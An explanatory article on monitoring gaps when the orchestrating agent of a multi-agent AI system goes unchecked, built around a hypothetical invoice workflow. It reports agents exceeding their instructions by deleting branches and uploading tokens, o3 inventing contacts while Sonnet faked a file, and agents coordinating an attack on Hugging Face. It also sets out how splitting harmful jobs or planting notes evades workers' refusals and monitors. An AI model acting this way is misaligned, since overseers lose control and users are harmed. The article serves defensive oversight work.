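# Leaving the orchestrating agent unmonitored: the blind spots it creates and how to check an orchestrator

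## What an orchestrator does and what it means to exempt it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works in a loop until a job ends. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, and the result goes back to the model. A multi-agent system links several agents. In one common arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator plans the job, assigns parts of it to other agents, called workers, and combines their results. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), guidance from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses.

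The system acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose wishes define what is authorised. Principals cannot watch every step themselves, so many rely on a monitor, which is a person, program or model that examines what an agent does and can raise an alert or block an action. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the usual software monitor as a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful. Sometimes the monitors cover the workers but not the orchestrator. The orchestrator then has an exemption, which is any arrangement, deliberate or accidental, that leaves it outside a check that applies to the other agents.

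### One job, from request to report

A hypothetical company uses an orchestrator and three workers to handle its suppliers' invoices. The reading worker extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank details from each invoice. The records worker can edit the company's file on each supplier, including the bank account. The payments worker prepares transfers, which wait in the banking software until a finance officer releases them. The company is the principal, and the finance officer acts on its behalf.

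On Monday the officer asks the orchestrator to process this week's invoices and get Friday's payments ready. The request specifies almost none of the steps, so the orchestrator makes a plan: read the twelve invoices, compare them with the supplier records, correct the records where they differ, and then prepare the transfers. It chooses a worker for each part and writes that worker an instruction. Passing a task to a worker, or a result back, is called a handoff.

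How much of the conversation a worker receives at a handoff depends on the software. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex can start a worker with the full conversation history or only the last few turns. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gives each worker a copy of the context and suppresses the dialogs that ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, the tool often starts workers on its own, and these workers can have different permissions, so one may only read files while another can edit them.

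Back at the company, the reading worker returns twelve sets of figures. One invoice, from a packaging supplier, includes a note giving a new bank account. The orchestrator could ask the finance officer about it, send the reading worker back for a second look, or accept the change. It accepts the change and tells the records worker to replace the old account number with the new one. The records worker never sees the invoice or the note. The payments worker then receives a list of twelve amounts and prepares the transfers. Finally, the orchestrator reports to the finance officer that twelve invoices were processed, one supplier record was updated, and the payments are ready. The officer reads the report and releases the money on Friday.

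The new account may be genuine, but the orchestrator alone decided to believe the note, and the final report describes that decision in only four words.

### What only the orchestrator sees and decides

The orchestrator has the whole request and all the results, while the workers "generally don't have visibility of the full task" (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). The orchestrator decides how to divide the job, which worker gets which part and what to tell each one. It also tracks progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop, according to *InconLens* (2026), a study of tools for diagnosing such systems.

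The orchestrator also controls what the workers learn from one another. Anthropic's guidance on coordination describes an automated code review in which one worker looks for security flaws and another assesses the architecture. If the security worker finds a flaw that bears on the architecture, the other worker learns of it only if the orchestrator recognises the connection and passes the finding on. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear or shrink to a summary after several such handoffs.

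Authority also reaches the workers through the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, uses "principal" more broadly than the definition above, for any party whose instructions a model should give weight to. Under its rules, an orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its workers, and it treats the results they return as information, not as instructions. A worker that follows these rules has good reason to treat the orchestrator's orders much as it would treat the company's own. The tendency is not limited to one company's models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists as a risk factor that agents receiving a request tend to assume somebody upstream has approved it.

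Designs seem to differ on whether the orchestrator also checks the workers' output. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for building agents from small models, includes quality assurance and failure handling among the orchestrator's duties. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), orchestration software for writing code confirms that an agent followed the prescribed steps and reached a declared end state, which does not establish that the output is correct. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an orchestrator that tracks completion also checks correctness. In the invoice system, the orchestrator may have a "done" report from the records worker but no evidence about whose bank account the new number belongs to.

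People outside the system may not know that the orchestrator exists. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, writes that in most deployed systems neither the workers nor the end users typically know about the orchestrator, which filters or edits messages without attribution. He gives no count to support this general description, and it doesn't fit some products, such as Claude Code, where users type requests straight to the orchestrator. It better fits the invoice company, where a supplier who asks why a payment went astray will hear about a records change and a transfer, both made by workers.

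### Four kinds of exemption

"The orchestrator is not monitored" can describe four different situations, and each needs a different repair.

The company may keep no record of the orchestrator. Its logs would then show that the records worker changed an account number at 10.42 on the orchestrator's instruction, but not what led to that instruction. An investigator could only guess what the orchestrator had read and whether it had considered asking the finance officer. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues treats a log of the full chain of actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs as a foundation for other controls.

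An orchestrator can also go unmonitored when its messages are logged but nobody reads them. This is easy to mistake for monitoring, because the company can truthfully tell an auditor that it logs everything. But a log that people open only after a loss can't prevent that loss. Leaving the log unread also wastes useful information. The orchestrator's messages are a good place to start reading, since *InconLens* describes them as a compact summary of the system's intermediate states, including assessments of progress and changes of strategy.

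A third company reviews the orchestrator but cannot stop it. Its reviewer may read the orchestrator's work only after it is finished, or may watch live but only be able to report concerns. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools or roll back actions, so that people are not left able to approve but unable to intervene. Timing matters as much as authority. Pramod and colleagues point out that catching some kinds of misuse afterwards is not enough, because nobody can recall leaked data, and money sent to a stranger's account is often just as hard to get back. Being able to block individual workers does not make up for being unable to stop the orchestrator. *PANDA* (2026), a design for fault-tolerant agent systems, reassigns a failed worker's task to another compatible agent. This is sensible when a worker has crashed,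 but if a monitor halted the worker because the task itself was wrong, the same mechanism could send the task out again.

In the fourth kind, alerts about the system go to the orchestrator itself. The fault is in the reporting line, the route by which a monitor's findings reach someone with the power to act on them. Suppose a monitor on the records worker flags the changed bank account, and the flag goes to the agent that ordered the change. That agent may reconsider, or it may carry on and leave the flag out of its report. Part of Claude Code works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check in which a classifier reviews a worker's full history before the results go back. If the classifier finds something suspicious, the system still delivers the results, but attaches a warning for the agent that started the worker. This is far from a complete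 exemption, because the same product checks the orchestrator's own actions and turns to a human after repeated blocks. The arrangement makes sense when the worker is the problem, for instance because a web page has hijacked it, but it gives much less protection when the orchestrator is the source.

One system can have several of these exemptions, and ending one may leave the others in place. A company that starts logging its orchestrator ends the first exemption but may create the second.

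No survey found so far measures how common any of the four is. The closest evidence is about how common orchestrated systems are. Reid and colleagues consulted companies including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and reported that as of mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Coding assistants were the main exception. Because they consulted only a selection of companies, their findings give a rough idea of where to look for these systems but not an estimate of how common they are.

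### Why a designer might leave it out

Some teams exempt the orchestrator without ever deciding to. A team that adds monitors one tool at a time will cover the agents that hold the tools, and may never discuss the agent that gives the orders. Other teams exempt the orchestrator deliberately, and their reasons have some merit.

Cost and delay are the most concrete reasons to exempt an orchestrator from monitoring. Its history is usually the longest in the system, since every plan, instruction and result passes through it. Pramod and colleagues show how the length of a history affects the cost of monitoring it. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every message reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 messages over a history of n. If each of the three invoice workers produces 20 messages and the orchestrator produces 200, the monitor reads 630 messages for the workers and 20,100 for the orchestrator.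 A monitor that reads each message once reads only 60 and 200, but it judges each message without its context. Real costs fall between these extremes, partly because a monitor need not give a verdict at every message. Monitoring the orchestrator can also delay the whole system, because workers wait for its instructions.

These figures are mainly an argument against human review of every step. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes such review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission requests anyway, so the delay often adds little scrutiny. Automated checks are less of a burden. Anthropic's classifier lets read-only tools through unexamined, runs a fast yes-or-no filter on riskier actions and reasons at length only about those the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's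 staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the check as the standard setting for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026, at a small extra cost, so expense is a weak reason to have no automated check at all.

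An orchestrator needs monitoring even if its designer trusts it because it runs on the best model in the system. Reid and colleagues note that when an orchestrator divides a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the failure affects every agent downstream. Fukui expects cost pressure to push companies towards cheaper models for their workers. Where that happens, it is natural to spend the monitoring budget on the weaker agents, which probably do make more mistakes per task, but each of their mistakes tends to affect less of the system. A capable model can also do more than it was asked to. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its models deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token and attempted changes to a live database. It attributes these to models taking more initiative than the user intended, a pattern it also documented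 in Claude Opus 4.6.

Guarding tools is sensible, but an agent can commit to a harmful action many messages before the final tool call. Pramod and colleagues locate harm in the agent's actions, because an attacker's message does nothing until an agent acts on it, and they count an alert as useful from that first commitment. Another argument for exempting the orchestrator assumes that harm happens only where agents use tools. On this view, an orchestrator that only writes instructions cannot move money, so a guard on the payments worker is enough. *Mozi* (2026), a system of agents for drug discovery, has a somewhat similar design. Hard-coded filters limit which tools each worker can reach, while the orchestrator judges progress using a self-correction prompt, with no separate critic.

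The belief has two weaknesses. First, some orchestrators have tools. The main agent in Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands itself. Second, a guard at the tool may be unable to tell whether the principal wanted the action. Anthropic explains that a worker receives the orchestrator's instruction in the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. A monitor that is shown only the payments worker would see a properly ordered transfer to the account on file. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it is still recognisable as an agent's choice.

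The last reason is the wish for one clear decision-maker. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, says that hierarchical systems have a clear chain of command, which makes tasks and accountability easier to manage. If a monitor could rewrite the orchestrator's plan, the workers would in effect answer to two planners, and after a failure the company would struggle to tell whose plan they had followed. This is a strong objection to a monitor that issues instructions, but a much weaker one to a monitor that can only hold the transfer to the packaging supplier until the finance officer has phoned to confirm the new account.

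## Finding out which agents are actually monitored

The surest way to find an exemption from monitoring is to write down what each monitor covers for every agent. Coverage means which of an agent's events are recorded, which are reviewed and which someone can stop. A coverage table with a row for each kind of event breaks "we monitor our agents" into smaller claims that an engineer can confirm or refute.

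### Building a coverage table

Five kinds of event are enough for most systems. A plan is an agent's decision about which steps to take. A handoff out gives another agent a task. A tool call is an action such as searching, editing a database or preparing a payment. A handoff back returns a result to the agent that set the task, and the final report tells the principal what happened. Every agent should start with all five rows, including events its designer believes it never performs, because a software update may change what it does. For example, the payments worker may start no workers of its own this month but begin to after the next update.

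The list of agents should come from the record of a real run, because architecture diagrams go out of date. Grouping the language model calls in that record by their instructions shows which agents took part. Any group that doesn't match an agent on the diagram is an unlisted agent. If the company has no such record, at least one agent is exempt from monitoring.

Each row then needs four entries. The first is whether a record exists, which is best confirmed by retrieving one, such as the plan the orchestrator made last Tuesday. The second is which person or program reviews the event and what they can see, since a monitor that receives a single tool call can judge much less than one that receives the whole history.

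The entry for who can stop the event should list only people or programs that can act before it takes effect, and should note what happens if a reviewer doesn't respond. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, in its advice on cybersecurity work, recommends that systems "fail closed", meaning an action stays blocked if its review times out. The last entry is who receives the alert, even if the recipient is another agent in the same system. Whether that is the right recipient is a separate question about how the checks are designed.

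It helps to mark whether each entry in the table is based on a setting or on something an engineer has observed. Entries based on settings show what the team intended, and they usually look better than the observed ones.

### The invoice system, row by row

Suppose the invoice company has attached a monitoring program to each of its three workers but none to the orchestrator. Each program keeps its worker's full history, can block any step and sends alerts to the engineer on duty. The table uses one set of rows for all three workers because their entries are identical. The orchestrator has no tools of its own, and the workers neither delegate nor report to the finance officer, so the table leaves out those events.

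| Agent | Event | Record | Who reviews it | Who can stop it | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Plan | None | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Orchestrator | Handoff out | In the workers' histories | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Orchestrator | Final report | Finance officer's inbox | Finance officer | Finance officer, by not releasing the money | Finance officer |
| Each worker | Plan | Worker's history | Monitoring program | Monitoring program | Duty engineer |
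| Each worker | Tool call | Worker's history | Monitoring program | Monitoring program | Duty engineer |
| Each worker | Handoff back | Worker's history | Monitoring program | Monitoring program | Duty engineer |

The orchestrator's handoff out is the easiest row to get wrong, because an engineer might reasonably enter the program that monitors the records worker as the reviewer. That program has a copy of the instruction to replace the packaging supplier's account number, but it uses the copy only to check that the worker followed the instruction. The worker did, so the program finds no problem, even though nobody has checked whether the instruction was right.

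The row for the final report looks much stronger because the finance officer can stop every payment, but she sees only a report that one supplier record was updated. If the entry gave only her name and not what she sees, the table would make this check look better than it is.

Percentages can hide the gap altogether. A month-end run might produce 1,000 events, 950 of them from the workers, because every lookup, comparison and edit counts as one. Watching every worker then gives

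coverage of events = reviewed events ÷ all events = 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95%

and covers none of the decision about whom to pay, which the orchestrator made when it believed the note. The percentage can even improve without any new check. If an update makes the workers log twice as many events, the figure rises to 1,900 ÷ 1,950, or about 97%. A monitor that watched only the orchestrator would score 5% on the original run and would have the decision in front of it.

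A better summary lists the decisions that could cost the principal money and identifies the row where an agent makes each one. The invoice company might list four: how much to pay, which account to pay into, whether to ask the finance officer about anything unusual, and what to tell her at the end. The reading worker extracts the amount, which its monitor checks. The orchestrator makes the other three decisions. Nobody reviews the first two of these, and the officer reads the final report with nothing to compare it against. The company therefore monitors 95% of its events but only one of its four important decisions. People may disagree about which decisions belong on the list, but that is more useful to argue about than how to count events.

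### OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's software kit for building systems of agents. Developers attach automatic checks, called guardrails, to an agent or a tool. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output, and a tool guardrail runs only on the tools it is attached to.

Which agent this leaves uncovered depends on how the developer connects the agents. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes an arrangement in which one agent hands control to the next, and the specialist that ends up with the conversation answers the user. If a triage agent hands a job to a records specialist, which hands it to a payments specialist, the input guardrail runs on the triage agent, the output guardrail runs on the payments specialist, and neither runs on the records specialist.

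The same guide also describes a "manager", an orchestrator that calls specialist workers as tools and writes the answer itself. Because the orchestrator is both the first and the last agent, its guardrails run on the request and the reply. The workers in between have no guaranteed checks except those on their tools.

| Event | Check available | What happens when the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the orchestrator | Input guardrail | The run stops with an error |
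| The orchestrator plans | None | – |
| The orchestrator instructs a worker | None | – |
| A worker calls a custom tool | Tool guardrail or human approval, where the developer has added one | The system refuses the call, or stops or pauses the run |
| A worker returns its result | None guaranteed | – |
| The orchestrator gives its final report | Output guardrail | The run stops with an error |

Here the orchestrator has guardrails and the workers may have none, but those guardrails check only the start and end of the orchestrator's work, and it makes most of its decisions in between. A developer also cannot simply attach a tool guardrail to the delegation. According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's guardrails documentation, tool guardrails do not apply to the call that passes control to another agent, and the function that turns an agent into a tool does not currently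 offer them.

In this design, the changed bank account would probably reach the finance officer without triggering an alarm. The input guardrail would examine a routine request to process invoices, and the output guardrail would examine a routine report. A guardrail on the record-editing tool would receive the new account number, but not the invoice it came from. The kit does have a good remedy, which is to mark the record-editing tool as needing approval so that the run pauses until a person accepts or rejects the edit. OpenAI confirms that the pause works even when the tool belongs to a worker agent called by another agent. For designs with a manager agent, it also advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Both measures depend on someone identifying the right tool.

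OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that input guardrails run alongside the model by default, so an agent may already have used a tool when the guardrail trips. A developer who wants the guardrail to count as a way of stopping the agent has to change that setting. Tool guardrails don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools that run shell commands, apply code patches or operate a computer. When a guardrail stops a run, the error goes to the program that started the run, and a person is notified only if the developer has written code to do that.

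OpenAI's pages don't make clear whether a worker called as a tool counts as the start of a new chain, in which case its own guardrails would run. A team can find out for the version it uses by giving one worker a guardrail that always trips and running the system once.

Keeping a record is separate from these checks. OpenAI's worked example of an assistant for a private equity firm combines a triage agent, specialists and guardrails with tracing, which logs what the agents do. Tracing can fill in the record column for every agent without changing the other three columns.

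### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code comes closer to covering its orchestrator. In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the software first applies the user's own rules for allowing or refusing actions, with some exceptions. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review, and almost everything else goes to the classifier. The same order applies inside each worker, and the software ignores any looser permission setting in the worker's definition.

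| Event | Who reviews it | Who can stop it | Who hears of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator plans | The user, in plan mode | The user, in plan mode | The user |
| The orchestrator reads files or edits the project | Usually nobody | The user's own rules | Usually nobody |
| The orchestrator takes a riskier action | Classifier | Classifier | The orchestrator and the user |
| The orchestrator delegates a task | Classifier | Classifier | The orchestrator and the user |
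| A worker takes a riskier action | Classifier | Classifier | The worker and the user |
| A worker returns its result | Classifier | Nobody | The orchestrator |

The checks inside the worker cannot replace the check on delegation, because a delegated task looks like the user's own request when it reaches the worker. *Ajar* (2026), a test of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call the testers presented when they put an instruction in the user's input. In recent versions, the classifier also reviews messages between agents before the software delivers them.

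The check on returned reports is weaker because the classifier can only attach a warning to a suspicious report. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work before relying on it. In both cases, the delegating agent decides what to do next.

Plans are the other weak row, because the classifier does not read the orchestrator's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool results so that hostile text in a file could not reach it. The company acknowledges that when an agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The same would be true of a bank account number. The classifier could still block the change because the finance officer never named the account,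 but it could not discover that the number came from a note on an invoice.

A person can fill that row by using plan mode, in which the agent proposes its steps and waits for approval before editing anything. People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of those requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely matters of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

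The coverage table's entry for who is told about a problem also depends on whether a user is present. Auto mode pauses and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but an unattended run may have nobody to ask. In Anthropic's original account of the design, the process ends at that point, whereas in its current documentation the blocked action does not happen and the agent keeps working. A coverage table for software that changes this often should include a date and a version number.

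### How often the check misses

An entry that names a classifier also needs an error rate. In Anthropic's original evaluation of auto mode, the classifier missed nine of 52 actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if the sample were random. Anthropic selected the actions from sessions where someone had already noticed a problem, so the sample wasn't random. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

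The cause of the misses matters more for orchestrators than the rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. An orchestrator often turns loose requests into specific orders, so it is likely to produce many such cases.

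A later study, which Anthropic published in August 2026, compared the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were working on a practice project, so people protecting something they care about may refuse more often. But the low stakes don't explain the decline as easily, and the decline is a reason not to fill a whole column of the table with one person's name.

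Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks that inserted artificial misbehaviour into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more convincing. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the kind of work they were doing.

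In another test in the same announcement, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted text succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test provides little information about what the classifier adds, because such attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode.

None of these figures separates delegations from other actions, so auto mode may catch bad handoffs more or less often than bad shell commands. The difference could be large, because a command can be judged by what it would do, while a delegation describes in ordinary language something that has not happened yet. A company that relies on the delegation check needs to measure how often it catches bad handoffs in the company's own system.

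A second reviewer may be worth adding even for a row with a good error rate. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. His colleagues found at least one action blocked by the classifier in roughly 10% of their session transcripts, so it was intervening regularly in ordinary work.

### Gaps among the workers

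The workers' rows need as much care as the orchestrator's, because either a system's design or a fault can leave workers unmonitored. The design of the Agents SDK, for example, can check an orchestrator's request and reply without checking its workers. While testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, a researcher from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a bug that had left workers' calls unmonitored. The bug was fixed within a day of being found.

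A simple count might reveal a bug like that, which reading the intended design would not. For each agent, an engineer can compare the number of events that should have gone to a monitor with the number of verdicts the monitor returned. If the records worker made 300 edits and the monitor returned 240 verdicts, 60 edits went through unexamined, even if the settings show monitoring as enabled. The two numbers need to come from independent sources, such as the database's log of edits and the monitor's log of verdicts. Otherwise, a single logging fault could remove the same events from both counts, and the numbers would still match. Counting each agent separately also matters, because in a combined total, a complete set of verdicts for a busy worker can hide a missing set for a quiet orchestrator.

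### Follow the function, not the label

The rows also have to cover the agents that direct the work in practice, even if the diagram labels them as something else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, after coordinating through a message board they had improvised. OpenAI had meant most of them to work in isolation, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they began to delegate and divide up tasks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports METR's finding that one lead agent "often coordinated and assigned" part of the work.

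A table drawn from the intended design would have had no row for an orchestrator, because the design had none. The incident also shows why the table needs separate columns for who receives alerts and who can stop a run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI adds that one internal team noticed early signs in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not see why those signs mattered. An alert can therefore reach someone who has the power to act but lacks the information to see why it matters, so the entry for who receives an alert should include what else that person knows.

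An engineer can find the agents that direct others by tracing where each task in a run came from. Any agent whose output became another agent's task has made a handoff out and needs that row, even if everyone calls it a worker. Instructions passed through shared files, databases and message boards count too, even without formal delegation. In the invoice system, the reading worker might save a comment in a supplier's file that says "urgent, pay first". If the payments worker finds the comment and moves that supplier to the top of the list, the reading worker has given an order that has no row in the company's table.

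## What goes wrong when the orchestrator is not watched

An empty cell in the coverage table marks a place that nobody monitors. The risks there depend on the stage of the job. While handing out work, the orchestrator can give a wrong order that looks authorised, split a harmful job into parts that look harmless, or borrow a worker's permissions. When the results come back, it can rely on the wrong report or assume that finished work has been checked. After someone stops the orchestrator, its workers may keep going.

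Each of these failures can happen by accident or on purpose. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it takes more initiative than the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, text planted in a file or web page hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. The first two are accidents, the third is intended by whoever planted the text, and the fourth is intended by the agent. The difference matters to an investigator, but the workers' records often look the same either way.

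### A wrong instruction looks authorised

The obvious standard for judging a worker is the task it received. In Claude Code, the classifier uses the user's messages to establish what the user authorised, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. This works in the orchestrator's own history, where the user's words and the agent's choices are easy to tell apart. Inside a worker, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the same rule would treat the orchestrator's choices as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore also checks tasks when the orchestrator delegates them.

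In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A monitor watching that agent can compare the vague request with the specific deletion. If an orchestrator had passed the deletion to a worker, the worker would have received an order to delete one named job, and its monitor would have confirmed that it deleted exactly that job. Nothing in the worker's history would have shown that the orchestrator had guessed which job the user meant.

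An instruction can also pass on a false belief. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested an exported mailing list, instead of replying that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The experiment had no formal orchestrator, but o3 handed Sonnet a task as an orchestrator would. A monitor that checked only whether Sonnet had tried to help would have found little wrong.

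The worker may not object either. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks. GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of them when it worked alone and 61.2% when it worked for a more permissive orchestrator. Telling the workers to refuse clearly harmful requests made little difference. The rate of full execution fell from 78% to 67% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and rose slightly for GPT-5. So a company can't rely on workers to question orders that their monitors accept.

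At the invoice company, the records worker's monitor accepts the new account number for the same reason. The records worker receives the same sentence whether the orchestrator took the note on the invoice at face value or a thief wrote the note to steer the orchestrator, which then passed on the order as its own.

Afterwards, the worker's history contains an instruction, a matching edit and a clean verdict, but no link to the finance officer's request or the invoice. An investigator can still look for details, such as an account number, that appear in the orchestrator's instruction but not in the principal's request. Any such detail reflects a decision that somebody should have reviewed, though it does not prove that anything went wrong, since orchestrators have to fill in details.

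### Harmful work arrives in harmless parts

A worker agent that would refuse a whole job may accept every piece of it when an orchestrator splits it up. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, studied how this happens by accident. They wrote 300 computer tasks in which the user's request was innocent but the danger lay in the task's surroundings or its result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks when working alone, and on 92.7% in a multi-agent system. In one example, Sonnet working alone recognised a phishing email and refused to run the attached script. When an orchestrator broke the same job into small steps, Sonnet downloaded and ran the script.

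To find the cause, the researchers took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out as a worker. They ran Sonnet alone on these tasks again, and it caused harm on 27.9% of them. When they replaced the user's request with the orchestrator's full list of subtasks, the figure rose to 79.1%. They also asked Sonnet to work out from that list what the user had wanted, and when they used its answer as the request, the figure was 86.1%.

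Because the researchers picked tasks that had already shown the problem, these percentages exaggerate how common it is. They are better evidence of its cause. Sonnet saw all the subtasks together and still missed the danger, so a monitor that collects every worker's instructions might miss it too, unless it also has the original request. The monitor might do somewhat better than Sonnet, since its job would be to look for harm rather than finish the task.

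Almost all the refusals in the multi-agent system came from the orchestrator, before it delegated anything. The researchers tested the system on 80 tasks and varied how finely the orchestrator had to divide the work. It refused 5 tasks when each handoff covered at most two steps, and 15 when it handed over the whole job at once. The worker refused only one or two tasks at any setting. The orchestrator is therefore the agent most likely to notice the danger, and if it doesn't, the worker is very unlikely to.

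In the deliberate version, somebody wants the harmful result. Ying and colleagues tested this by giving each of 49 tasks first to a single agent and then to an orchestrator and worker running on the same model. With delegation, the share of tasks fully executed rose from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 14.3% to 63.3% for Qwen3-Max. But it fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fell slightly for Kimi K2.5.

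The increases overstate the effect of delegation, because the orchestrators worked under pressure, such as a deadline, that the single agents did not face. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's rate was 46.9%, so delegation alone seems to explain about a third of its increase. "Full execution" is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it means only that the worker completed the instruction it received, which could be harmless if the orchestrator had removed the dangerous part.

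The test with tools gives clearer evidence because it counts malicious actions. A grading model judged that GPT-5's instructions kept the harmful intent in 5 of the 49 tasks, yet the worker made malicious tool calls in 17. So in at least 12 tasks, the worker took a malicious action after receiving instructions that the grader had considered clean. Claude's worker made no malicious calls, mainly because it refused about two-thirds of the tasks. Whether this failure occurs depends heavily on which model does the work.

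Information can combine in a similar way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of how agents receive and use permissions, gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts. By combining them, it may infer a relationship that no single source reveals. If a different worker reads each source, every worker stays within its permissions, and only the orchestrator has all the information.

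The finance officer would surely refuse an order to send the packaging supplier's money to an account that the company knows only from a note, but no worker receives that order. The records worker updates a number, and the payments worker pays the account on file. An orchestrator might divide the job this way because the company's tools are organised this way, or because it (or whoever has hijacked it) is trying to keep the workers from seeing the whole plan. Each worker's history looks ordinary on its own, but reading the two together in time order shows that the supplier's account number changed shortly before the first payment to the new account, which an accountant would want to look into.

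### A worker lends its permissions

Companies often give each agent only the permissions it needs, but an agent that lacks a permission may still be able to ask one that has it to act on its behalf. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) defines it as a less-privileged component causing a more-privileged one to misuse authority it legitimately holds. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites in its study of the same failure in agent software.

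All delegation involves some borrowing of this kind, so a rule against it would forbid orchestrators altogether. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) instead draws the line at whether the original requester had authority to cause the action, even if only somebody else could perform it. For example, a payment service can move a customer's money, even though the customer cannot operate the banking system, because the customer had the right to cause the payment.

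The rule has a simple mathematical form. Let C₀ be the set of actions that the original requester may cause, and let Cᵢ be the set that remains after i handoffs. Authority may stay the same or shrink at each handoff, but never grow:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

If C₀ includes converting a file but not overwriting it, then no chain of handoffs can produce permission to overwrite it.

The hard part is deciding what belongs in C₀. The finance officer asked the orchestrator to process the invoices and get the payments ready. That clearly covers preparing twelve transfers, but much less clearly covers changing where a supplier gets paid. If the orchestrator decides this itself, it sets its own limits and the rule restrains very little. Recording who delegated to whom does not solve this either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that existing standards can record a chain of delegation without narrowing the authority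 that passes along it.

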